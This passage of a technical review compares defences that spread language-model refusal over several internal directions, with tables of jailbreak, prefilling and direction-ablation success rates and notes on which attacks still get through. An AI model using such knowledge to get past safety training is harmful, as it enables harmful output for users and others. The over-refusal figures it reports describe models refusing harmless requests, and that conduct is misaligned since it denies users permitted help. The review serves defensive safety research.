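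Because the directions weaken together, each one also adds less protection. If an attack has a 20% chance of disabling any one of five directions, it disables all five about 0.03% of the time when the failures are independent, but 20% of the time when they always coincide. In the second case, four of the directions add no protection. The figures for Llama3-8B lie between these extremes. Dung and Mai similarly argue that the benefit of combining different safety techniques depends on how correlated their failures are.

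GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all refined their prompts against the defended model, but they optimised for a harmful answer, not specifically for low activity along all five directions. Wollschläger and colleagues have shown that a prompt search can target a chosen direction, and a search that targeted all five would be a harder test.

### The five silent directions

Directions 6 to 10 had similarities of about zero on every kind of prompt. Half of the listed directions were thus inactive when the finished model refused, even though Coalson and Hong's training had supposedly forced the model to build a new way to refuse in each round.

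A separate count might seem to contradict this. Coalson and Hong added each direction to three finished models, and also checked which directions were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones:

| Number of directions that | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cut harmless answers below 80% when added | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| cut harmless answers below 50% when added | 3 | 4 | 2 |
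| cut harmless answers below 10% when added | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| were more active on harmful prompts | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Eight directions in Llama3-8B passed the activity test, so at least three of the silent ones must have passed. However, a difference can be statistically significant and still tiny, and a direction with almost no activity is unlikely to be causing refusals. The results for addition are more useful because they show that some directions kept their effect through later rounds, even though L_safe did nothing to maintain them. But only two to four directions per model, when added, made the model refuse more than half of harmless prompts.

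Coalson and Hong suggest that in later rounds the model may have learned to refuse through nonlinear operations, which no single direction captures. The earlier work on word vectors makes this plausible, because information there remained usable after a linear classifier could no longer detect it. After 35 rounds of removal, Ravfogel and colleagues' linear classifier identified a word's gender association only 49.3% of the time, down from 100%, but a small neural network still identified it 85% of the time.

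Another explanation is the way the search works. If the training has succeeded, removing any single direction should not stop refusal, so the search has less and less to find. It still returns its best candidate, which might be a vector that can trigger refusal but that the model never uses. The weak rule against repetition could also let through a near-copy of earlier directions. Once Coalson and Hong subtracted the shared part, only a small component would remain, and there would be little reason to expect activity along it.

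The silent directions may also be real backups that activate only when others fail. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such compensation in models recalling facts. When researchers remove one layer, later layers partly make up for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-understood case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Three attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, help the model complete a sentence with the right name. Removing all three lowered its preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three together with those eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would predict.

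Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the model is intact. We therefore can't tell from near-zero activity whether directions 6 to 10 do anything. They measure the effect of removing a component both in the intact model and after the main components have been removed. Removing a backup has a much larger effect in the second case, while removing an irrelevant component has almost no effect in either. In GPT-2 small, this comparison ranked the known backup heads far more accurately than any score taken from the intact model alone.

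The same comparison would work for refusal directions. A researcher could remove directions 1 to 5, check whether 6 to 10 become active on harmful prompts, and then test whether removing those as well raises attack success. Coalson and Hong's cumulative test covers part of this. Attack success was still only 1% after they removed all ten directions, so removing 6 to 10 on top of the first five made at most a one-point difference. Directions 6 to 10 may still have some backup role that the mechanism outside the list conceals.

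Even a positive result would need careful interpretation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that some apparent self-repair in the GPT-2 case comes from components that already oppose the main ones in the intact model. Removing the main components weakens this opposition, so the output partly recovers without any backup becoming active.

If directions 6 to 10 stay inactive even when the others are removed, removing them during training changed almost nothing, and the later rounds would have amounted to more refusal training with about five directions removed. That extra training may still have helped. In Gemma2-2B, attack success kept falling until the seventh round, by which point the model had seen the same harmful prompts seven times. A control that repeats the fifth round's removal for the same number of passes would show whether the later gains came from removing more directions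 or from training longer.

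## How the multi-direction method performs against attacks and rival defences

Coalson and Hong's method, which they call fail-closed alignment, had the lowest average attack success of the five defences they compared, at 1.64%. Latent adversarial training, which doesn't single out any refusal direction, had 2.08%, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearer advantage of fail-closed alignment is that models trained with it still answer most harmless requests. But it leaves some serious gaps. For example, one defended model gives harmful answers more than 80% of the time when an attacker supplies the first few words of its reply.

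### The models and attacks

Coalson and Hong trained Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. They adjusted all the weights in the first four models. For Qwen they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The researchers took 200 harmful requests from two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and applied six attacks to each. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR searched for new prompts against every defended model. The other three attacks, which did not adapt to the model, were a set of human-written templates, PAP (which uses a language model to rephrase a request persuasively) and FlipAttack (which scrambles the word order). The HarmBench judge decided which answers were harmful. GCG is slow, so the researchers ran it on only 100 requests for Qwen.

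### The rival defences

Augmented refusal training, a method from Qi and colleagues that DeepRefusal also uses, teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains a model against attacks that alter the vectors representing the prompt's tokens before they enter the first layer. This avoids searching for attack text, which takes a lot of computation because a word can't change by a small amount. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) use ten gradient updates at each training step to look for a small change to the vectors that makes a particular harmful answer more likely. The model then learns to refuse with that change in place, and training on ordinary conversations preserves its helpfulness. CAT took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier defence from Mazeika and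 colleagues that runs GCG during training.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes similar changes deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies them to the residual stream at four layers, limiting the size of each change but not its direction. Combining LAT with refusal training and changes to the token vectors cut PAIR's success rate on Llama3-8B to 3.3%, compared with 14.3% for refusal training alone, but used about nine times as much computation.

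Circuit breakers, a related design, redirect the internal states that lead to harmful answers so that the model produces gibberish instead. Coalson and Hong did not include circuit breakers in the comparison, though they took their harmful training prompts from the circuit-breaker data set.

### Average attack success

These are the attack success rates for each model, averaged over the six attacks:

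| Defence | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 10.9% | 40.9% | 47.5% | 28.5% | 28.4% |
| Augmented refusal training | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 39.6% | 9.0% | 11.11% |
| CAT | 8.8% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 6.6% | 1.0% | 4.53% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 7.4% | 2.7% | 3.25% |
| LAT | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 2.08% |
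| Fail-closed alignment | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 1.1% | 1.64% |

Fail-closed alignment leads LAT by 0.44 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 points in its favour to 0.002 points in LAT's favour. After adjustment for the number of comparisons, the p-value is 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The leads over the other three defences are significant.

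This calculation covers only the choice of prompts. It treats the models, attacks and training runs as fixed, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold for a sixth model or a seventh attack. I expect the ranking to be fragile, since LAT did better on two of the five models.

Which of the two methods has the lower average depends on the attacks included. Without PAIR, the averages would be 0.6% for LAT and 1.5% for fail-closed alignment, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% without FlipAttack.

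Fail-closed alignment did best against PAIR. It held PAIR's success rate to at most 4% on every model, while each rival defence allowed at least 17.5% on one or more models. On Llama2-7B, CAT raised PAIR's success rate from 11% to 31%. PAIR often hides a harmful request inside a fictional scenario, and Coalson and Hong suggest that a model with more refusal directions may recognise more kinds of harm. They did not test this explanation.

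The poor average for augmented refusal training comes largely from Gemma2-9B, where it barely reduced attack success. On the other four models, attack success averaged 4.0%, about the same as with CAT.

The comparison favours fail-closed alignment because Coalson and Hong chose among its training rounds using five of the six attacks, whereas they used ready-made versions of the rival models where they could and otherwise followed the recommended settings. The differences between the best defences are small compared with the errors that automated judges make. For example, some of the remaining responses counted as GCG successes began with a compliant phrase and then turned into a refusal.

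### Harmless requests and training cost

The defences differ more in how they treat harmless requests. The table averages the results over the five models. The last column counts how many times each training update runs the model forward and backward:

| Defence | Safe XSTest questions answered | Alpaca instructions answered | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
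| None | 92.4% | 98.4% | 6.6 | – |
| Augmented refusal training | 58.8% | 96.8% | 4.9 | 1 |
| CAT | 46.4% | 94.7% | 5.6 | 11 |
| DeepRefusal | 59.6% | 94.2% | 5.8 | 1 |
| LAT | 61.2% | 94.0% | 5.9 | 11 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 79.6% | 97.5% | 6.3 | about 2 |

Fail-closed models answered an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts across XSTest and Alpaca, compared with 77.6% for LAT models. Most of that gap comes from XSTest, whose safe questions resemble dangerous ones. XSTest results varied widely between models. Fail-closed Llama2-7B answered 46% of the questions, down from 72% before training and below DeepRefusal's 60%.

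The XSTest comparison is not entirely fair, because fail-closed training included other questions from XSTest and other instructions from Alpaca, while the published versions of CAT and LAT used general conversations from the UltraChat data set. The XSTest sample had only 50 questions, so each one counts for two percentage points. MT-Bench is a better test of side effects, since none of these methods trained on it. Fail-closed alignment still came first on that test.

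LoRA may reduce over-refusal further. When Coalson and Hong used it on Gemma2-9B instead of adjusting all the weights, the model answered an average of 94.4% of harmless prompts, up from 86.1%, and attack success changed little. They suggest that training fewer weights may limit side effects.

Counting only the passes per update underestimates the total computation for fail-closed alignment, which goes through its training data up to ten times. But the data set has only about 10,000 examples, and ten rounds may be more than necessary. In Gemma2-2B, attack success stopped falling after the seventh round, and much of the improvement came by the fourth or fifth. Using a quarter of the data in each round raised average attack success across all six attacks only from 1.1% to 2.2%. Coalson and Hong estimate that fewer rounds, less data and LoRA could together cut training computation by a factor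 of about eight.

Training took about 6% of the project's 5,200 GPU hours, while generating the attacks took 80%.

### Where the defence fails

FlipAttack succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed version of Gemma2-9B, down from 82% against the undefended model, but LAT and DeepRefusal both reduced its success rate to zero. This result accounts for over two-fifths of the total attack success against fail-closed alignment across all models and attacks. Coalson and Hong suggest that a more capable model may be better at unscrambling the request. However, FlipAttack succeeded only 3% of the time on the larger Qwen model, so they think Gemma2-9B may be an outlier.

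Fail-closed alignment was weaker against prefilling, in which Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer and let each model continue. It reduced average attack success from 49.6% to 21.7%, and kept it at or below 5.5% in both Gemma models and Qwen. But attack success was between 83.5% and 87.5% in Llama3-8B, even though that model gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests with ten refusal directions removed.

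A likely reason is that the training examples teach the model to refuse from the first word, but not to stop once it has started a harmful answer. DeepRefusal's version of Llama3-8B had the same weakness when trained with direction removal alone, and adding harmful openings to the training data almost eliminated it. The same addition might work for fail-closed alignment, and Coalson and Hong say that some models may need it. It is less clear why the Gemma and Qwen models resisted prefilling without being trained on such examples.

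An attacker can also simply keep trying. In a repeated-sampling attack, a program makes random changes to the characters of a request until one version works or it reaches a limit. These are the shares of requests that drew at least one harmful answer within 7,200 attempts:

| Defence | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 82% |
| Augmented refusal training | 58% | 12% |
| CAT | 22% | 48% |
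| DeepRefusal | 24% | 8% |
| LAT | 20% | 10% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 14% | 12% |

Fail-closed alignment did best on Llama2-7B, but DeepRefusal and LAT did slightly better on Gemma2-2B. The attack's success rate against the fail-closed models had almost stopped rising by the end. On Llama2-7B, it rose from 13.9% after 6,000 attempts to 14.0% after 7,200. The attack may therefore fail on most of the remaining requests, however long it runs.

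Coalson and Hong also compared fail-closed alignment with DeepRefusal on a newer model, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. On average, attacks succeeded 46% of the time with no defence, 1.9% with fail-closed alignment and 0.7% with DeepRefusal. Most of the gap between the two defences comes from GCG, which they ran on only 50 requests. It succeeded on five with fail-closed alignment and two with DeepRefusal. But the DeepRefusal model answered only 38% of the safe XSTest questions and 91.8% of the Alpaca requests, while the fail-closed model answered 100% and 99.5%. For a general-purpose assistant, answering more safe requests seems well worth the small loss of protection.

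### Whether a defence needs to identify refusal directions

LAT and CAT never estimate a refusal direction, yet LAT was about as good as fail-closed alignment at stopping prompt attacks. If identifying directions has a distinct benefit, it should show up when an attacker removes them. Coalson and Hong tested this by removing either the difference in means or a direction found by a new gradient search:

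| Defence | Llama3-8B, difference in means removed | Llama3-8B, searched direction removed | Average, four models and both removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 93.0% | 75.4% |
| Augmented refusal training | 2.0% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| CAT | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 11.8% |
| LAT | 51.5% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 0.0% | 17.0% | 2.5% |

Fail-closed alignment had the best average of the five defences, and LAT had the worst. But LAT can stop most prompt attacks in a model that still depends heavily on one direction. This weakens the case that a model needs several refusal directions to withstand prompt attacks, though they may matter more when an attacker has access to the weights.

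The advantage of fail-closed alignment is uneven. On Llama3-8B, CAT and augmented refusal training withstood the removal of a searched direction about as well, at 13.5% and 16% compared with 17%, even though neither method had removed any directions during training. Broad training against many kinds of disturbance can apparently produce some of the same resilience, at least when an attacker removes one direction at a time. Coalson and Hong did not report how the rival models perform when an attacker removes several directions together.

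Abbas and colleagues studied how such training changes refusal in Llama-2-7B. They trained one model with LAT and another with changes to the token vectors, as in CAT. When they removed each model's own refusal direction, the CAT-style model still refused 38.1% of harmful requests, roughly twice as many as the original or the LAT model. Its refusal was also slightly less concentrated, with the leading direction accounting for 43.8% of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 49.4% in the original and 54% in the LAT model.

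The ranking matches Coalson and Hong's averages, where CAT also withstood removal better than LAT. But Abbas and colleagues used an earlier form of LAT that changes a single layer and doesn't aim for a particular harmful answer. The later form did much better on the same base model, where attacks succeeded only 7% of the time after removal of the difference in means. The confidence intervals for the original and LAT models also overlap, so the evidence that LAT made Llama-2-7B more vulnerable is weak.

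*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a defence that lowers attack success without spreading refusal over more directions. The study applied R2D2 to Mistral-7B and examined the model at several points during training. R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful prompts, uses GCG to strengthen some of them at each step, and trains the model to refuse them.

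| | Step 50 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, GCG prompts prepared in advance | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Attack success, GCG prompts optimised against that version | 0% | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Safe XSTest questions refused | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Harmless requests answered fully helpfully | 0% | 15% | 25% |

The model blocked every attack at step 50 only because it refused everything. As it became more useful, the attacks began to work again. Coalson and Hong optimised three of their attacks against each defended model. The first two rows show that, at step 250, testing only with prompts prepared in advance would have missed more than nine-tenths of the successes.

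To estimate how many directions were involved, Lan and colleagues collected difference-in-means vectors from many layers and token positions and calculated their effective rank, which equals 1 if all the vectors lie along one line and rises as they spread out. The effective rank stayed near 1.24 throughout training, but the most usable refusal direction moved from around layer 24 to the first layer. Ordinary fine-tuning rotated the leading directions further than R2D2 did (up to 53 degrees, compared with 43) but left the model easier to attack.

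Lan and colleagues point out that the effective rank doesn't count separate ways to refuse. They also calculated it without scaling the vectors to the same length, so the longest ones dominate. The study covers one model and one training run per method. But it does show that low attack success is poor evidence of redundancy, since a model can achieve it just by refusing more.

### Tests that are still missing

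The same problem arises when researchers remove directions from a defended model. At step 500, removing three directions from the R2D2 model cut the success of the prepared prompts from 25% to zero, but the model also refused 96.8% of safe questions. At step 50, removing three directions ended all refusals of safe questions and left attack success at zero, because the model produced only empty or nonsensical text. Lan and colleagues therefore say that to demonstrate fail-closed redundancy, researchers must show that the model keeps refusing harmful requests after the removal and stays useful on harmless ones.

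Coalson and Hong measured over-refusal in the intact models, but for the models with directions removed they reported only attack success. Their training removes the listed directions on every harmful request and never on a harmless one, so a model could learn to refuse whenever they are missing. It would then resist attacks that remove all ten directions without having a backup that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Running harmless prompts with the ten directions removed would show whether this happened. Including such prompts in training, as DeepRefusal does, would discourage the shortcut.

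The published results, including those for the rival defences, come from the researchers who designed the method. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or an attack designed to suppress all the learned directions together. The researchers' code is public, so other groups could do both.

Coalson and Hong did not test any reasoning models because, they say, suitable benchmarks and attacks were lacking. The method may be difficult to apply to such models. Each round begins by looking for a direction whose removal disables refusal, and Winninger found no such direction in the larger Qwen3 models with any of the extraction methods tried. A version for these models might have to remove several directions together, starting in the first round.

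## Varying the wording of refusals to spread them over more directions

Coalson and Hong accept that ordinary training concentrates refusal in a few directions, and add further training to correct it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asks why the concentration happens. Part of the cause seems to be that a large share of the refusals in the training data open with the same word. When Labunets fine-tuned a small model on refusals with more varied openings, removing one direction disabled fewer of them. This defence would be very easy to apply, because it changes only the text of the training examples. Labunets did not test it against an attacker who removes several directions.

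### How repetitive refusals are

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured how varied the wording is in three collections of safety data. In WildJailbreak's refusals, the number of different word pairs was only 4.8% of the total. The figures for the other two collections were 10.3% and 15.2%, compared with 20.5% for general-purpose training data.

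Trained models also repeat the same wording when they refuse. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) counted the openings that instruction-tuned models from three families used in their answers to 2,000 harmful prompts. The Llama model began 768 of its answers with one of four openings, all starting with "I can't".

### How the first word pushes activations

A chat model chooses the first token of its answer from the final-layer activation h at the end of the prompt. Each token k in the vocabulary has a vector w_k, and the model scores the token by how far h extends along w_k. It then converts the scores into probabilities p_k.

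Suppose a training example pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal that begins with token r. The loss for that token is −log p_r, and its gradient with respect to h is:

g = −w_r + Σₖ pₖwₖ = W(p − e_r)

Here W is the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, p is the list of probabilities, and e_r is a list with a 1 for token r and 0 everywhere else. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards the vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average of the token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities p.

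If every refusal begins with "I", then w_r is the same whether the prompt concerns malware or poison. Unless the second term varies a lot between prompts, all harmful prompts get nearly the same push. If half of the refusals began with "Sorry" instead, half of the prompts would be pushed towards a different vector.

The same formula explains why the first token matters more than later ones. When the model gives the correct token a probability near 1, p is almost equal to e_r and the gradient nearly vanishes. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that this happens later in a refusal, because even a base model can continue a refusal that has already started. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token in a given refusal rose sharply after the first few positions. But it levelled off at around 0.5, and their proof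 assumes values close to 1, so later tokens presumably still contribute something. Qi and colleagues had already found that safety training changes a model's token probabilities mostly at the first few positions.

Labunets's analysis covers only the first token and only supervised fine-tuning. Training changes activations indirectly, by adjusting weights, so Labunets measured the real change by taking one tiny training step on a single example, recording how the activation moved, and then restoring the weights.

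### Stable rank and the first-token lemma

Stable rank measures how concentrated a set of vectors is. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix M, and σ₁, σ₂, … as its singular values from largest to smallest, it is:

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The numerator is the total squared length of the rows. The denominator is the part of that total along whichever single direction captures the most. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and it rises as they spread out. Removing one direction can therefore take away at most 1/sr(M) of the total squared length. At a stable rank of 4, for example, that is at most a quarter, but removing four directions could still take away everything.

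Labunets applies this measure to the first tokens of the refusals. Let E be a matrix with one row per training example and one column per vocabulary token, containing a 1 where a refusal begins with that token and 0 elsewhere. For N refusals, of which c_max share the commonest first token, the lemma is:

sr(E) = N / c_max

The proof uses the fact that each refusal has only one first token. The columns of E are therefore perpendicular, and its nonzero singular values are the lengths of its nonzero columns. A token that opens c refusals gives a column of length √c, so the squared lengths add up to N and the largest squared length is c_max.

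For 80 refusals, the lemma gives:

| First tokens | Count of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 80 | 1 |
| One opens 40, and the other 40 all differ | 40 | 2 |
| Eight, used equally | 10 | 8 |
| Sixteen, used equally | 5 | 16 |

The second row contains 41 different openings, but its stable rank is only 2. Adding rare alternatives therefore barely raises the stable rank while one opening dominates. Variation after the first token doesn't count, so "I'm sorry" and "I can't" are treated as the same opening because both begin with "I". In *From Threat to Tool*, 768 of the 2,000 Llama answers begin the same way, so their stable rank would be at most 2.6 (2,000 divided by 768) even if all the other answers began differently.

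The lemma describes only the training targets, and the activations may vary less than the targets do. The final-layer gradients for the whole data set are (P − E)Wᵀ, where P holds the model's predicted probabilities. Both P and W can reduce the differences between openings. For instance, the vectors in W for "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" might point in similar directions.

The gradients then have to pass back through the earlier layers. Labunets proves that if one invertible matrix B carried every prompt's gradient from a layer to the one before it, the stable rank of the gradient matrix G could change only within these limits:

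sr(G)/κ² ≤ sr(GB) ≤ κ² sr(G)

Here κ is the largest factor by which B stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. The bound is of little use in practice. A transformer treats each prompt somewhat differently, and when Labunets fitted a single shared map to 80 gradients, the map's κ was about 15, which would allow the stable rank to change by a factor of more than 200. The case for varied openings therefore depends on measurements.

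### Training steps and the refusal direction

All the measurements come from OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published versions from each stage of its training. The base version rarely refused, and removing a difference-in-means direction from it had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, removing the direction did reduce refusals.

The reduction was much larger after the later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning, although the stable rank barely changed. Refusal became easier to remove without becoming more concentrated, which suggests that stable rank is not the whole explanation.

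Labunets then used seven sets of harmful prompts to check whether training steps on the finished model move activations along the refusal direction. When the training target was the first token of the model's own refusal, the activations moved towards refusal on average. When the target was the first token of a compliant answer or of random English text, they moved away from it. The gradient formula predicts this. The model already gives "I" a high probability as the first token, so training it on any other token pushes the activation away from the vector for "I".

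At layer 7, the main axis of these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. That is only a partial match, but it is far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random vectors in this model. Labunets also calculated the stable rank of the refusal residuals, which are the activations on harmful prompts minus the average harmless activation. The stable rank was about 1 to 3 for both the residuals and the changes.

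The match was weaker beyond the main axis. At layer 7, the overlap between the remaining directions depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the target was a refusal. The finished model already had a refusal direction before Labunets took any of these steps, so the experiment shows that more refusal training would reinforce that direction. This is only indirect evidence of how the direction first arose.

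### Varied openings in the unchanged model

Next, Labunets kept 80 harmful prompts fixed and changed only the refusals paired with them, using between 1 and 16 openings. More openings gave gradients with a higher stable rank from layer 15 back to layer 7, and the value at layer 7 was 1.9 to 2.5 times that at layer 15. The stable rank at layer 7 ranged from half to almost twice that of the first-token matrix, so the lemma predicts the trend in stable rank much better than its size.

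A second analysis compared nine groups of 80 prompts, all of which the model refused. WildJailbreak pairs each prompt with a refusal, and the groups differed in how many different first tokens these refusals had. Groups with more varied first tokens had residuals with a higher stable rank. In these groups, removing the refusal direction increased harmful answers less, but reduced refusals only slightly less.

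This second result is a correlation, since no training took place. Prompts whose written refusals begin differently probably also differ in topic and style, and that alone would spread out the activations and make any single direction fit less well. The model's own refusals to these prompts also varied far less than those in the data set.

### Fine-tuning on chemistry questions

The third experiment avoids this problem by keeping the questions the same. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals whose first tokens were spread as evenly as possible over 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. By the lemma, the stable ranks of the targets were 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two fall short of 12 and 16 because 40 isn't divisible by either number.

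Labunets fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version and chose the first checkpoint of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions. Matching the copies' refusal rates matters because a model that refuses less often has fewer refusals to lose. Labunets then estimated a refusal direction at layer 8 and removed it. Copies trained on more openings had residuals with a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals.

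Labunets also tracked two of the copies during training. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, or 22 and 15 fewer refusals on 40 questions.

This is the best evidence that wording affects how easily refusal can be removed, but the experiment is small. The drop was also largest when each copy first reached its highest refusal rate, and it shrank with further training. Longer training therefore seems to protect refusals too, and Labunets compared copies that had trained for different numbers of steps.

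The study is also limited to one small model family in English, and the refused questions were harmless. Labunets estimated each direction on the same prompts used to test its removal, which favours the attacker, but removed only one direction at a time, which favours the defender. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

### A higher stable rank without a backup

A higher stable rank can mean that different prompts rely on different directions, which isn't the same as giving each prompt several. Take two models that refuse when either of two entries exceeds 0.8, with harmless prompts at (0, 0):

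| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on harmful prompts | all (1, 1) | half (1, 0), half (0, 1) |
| Stable rank | 1 | 2 |
| Refusals left after removing the first entry | all | half |
| Refusals left after removing both entries | none | none |

Model A has a backup for every prompt despite its stable rank of 1, while model B has no backups because each of its refusals depends on one entry. Training on varied openings could easily produce something like model B, since each prompt comes with a single opening.

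Model B has an advantage against the attack Labunets used. In both models, the difference in means lies along (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0) in model A, but (0.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 0.5) in model B, which would still trigger a refusal if the threshold were a little below 0.5. A model can therefore have smaller losses under that attack and still have no redundancy. Coalson and Hong's training requires the model to refuse the same prompt with all the listed directions missing, which varying the wording does not require. Removing several directions together from the copy trained on 16 openings would show how much it resembles model B.

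### Longer refusals

Shairah and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, change the length and structure of refusals. Their extended refusals begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline the request, then explain the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests with such answers and 5,711 harmless examples. After they removed one refusal direction, the models still refused most harmful requests, according to two automated judges:

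| Model with extended refusals | Refusals, Qwen2.5-14B as judge | Refusals, Llama Guard 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96.7% | 89.3% |

Removing a refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in the original models. The difference is large and appears in three models, so in that respect the evidence is stronger than for varied openings. However, comparing the new models with the originals doesn't separate the effect of longer answers from that of additional safety training. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the format explains some of the improvement, since additional training on ordinary refusals barely helped Llama-3-8B withstand the removal of a direction.

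Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals disperse the safety signal over several dimensions. Their evidence is the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After the removal, the original models kept 62% to 74% of that distance and the new ones kept 82% to 90%. But distance doesn't reliably predict whether a model refuses. The new Llama model kept refusing even though its distance ended up smaller than the original's (61 compared with 83). The researchers didn't calculate a stable rank or remove several directions together, so their results don't show how many directions the new refusals use.

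### Spreading over tokens and over directions

Spreading refusal over more tokens gives a model more opportunities to refuse, which is also the purpose of training on harmful answer openings, while using more directions gives it more ways to refuse at each opportunity. Spreading refusal over tokens doesn't protect against ablation by itself. If a model expresses refusal along the same direction at each of 100 tokens, ablating that direction removes all 100 signals, because ablation usually acts at every position. If a model uses five directions but only at the first token, an attacker might get past all five by supplying a harmful opening.

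Extended refusals did withstand removal, so something other than the number of tokens must have changed. One possibility, based on Labunets's lemma, is that their first token varies. An overview of phishing and an overview of explosives will probably begin with different words, even if nobody planned it.

Another possibility is that the attack removed the wrong direction. If a model opens with a neutral overview, its activations at the end of the prompt don't have to encode a refusal yet. Researchers usually estimate the direction there, so they may miss whatever triggers the refusal a few sentences later. In that case, an attacker might do much better by estimating the direction from activations later in the answer. Trying this on the models of Shairah and colleagues would help distinguish the two explanations.

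### Effects on harmless requests

Changing the format of refusals may also reduce over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied where the refusal sentence appeared. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Position of the refusal sentence | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered |
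|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 39% | 2% |
| Middle | 58% | 3% |
| End | 60% | 2% |
| Left out, explanation only | 71% | 2% |

On a second set of harmful requests, leaving the sentence out raised the share answered from 2% to 6%. Kim and Kim also tried 15 different phrasings of the refusal sentence. This reduced over-refusal compared with the standard wording, but by less than leaving the sentence out did. They suggest that a stock refusal teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request. They did not remove any directions, so the study can't show whether the same changes make refusal harder to disable.

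Liu and colleagues doubt that more varied data can achieve much, because refusals have to be direct and unambiguous, which limits how much their wording can vary. They propose changing the training objective instead. Their proposal doesn't settle whether concentrating variance in a few directions is harmful, because they describe it as a penalty on such concentration but give a formula that rewards it.

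## Protecting several directions when model weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change the model, and the developer can't recall the copies or make users install a safer version. Some users fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, such as answering medical questions, and accidentally weaken its refusals. Others edit or retrain it to remove refusal on purpose. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that such versions of nearly every popular model appear within days of its release. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 models with altered safety behaviour in public repositories.

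Two defences from 2026 address these problems. RefusalGuard prevents fine-tuning from changing a set of refusal directions, and Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) makes the refusal direction harder to find. Both can involve several directions, but neither is designed to give the model another way to refuse.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three chat models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday instructions. During training, they re-estimated the refusal direction as a difference in means and compared it with the original. The direction drifted in every model, most sharply during the first pass through the data, and the drift was always strong in the layers near the output.

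To test whether the drift contributes to the loss of refusal, Du and colleagues tried to prevent it. Their method, ProCon, records how far the activations on each training answer extend along the original refusal direction r̂, and penalises any change:

L = L_task + α × (average over examples of Σ |r̂ · h_now − r̂ · h_original|)

The sum runs over all layers and answer tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty throughout training hurt performance on the task, so the best version applies it only during the first few passes. These are the attack success rates, averaged over six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks:

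| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | One direction held early | Same, plus 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

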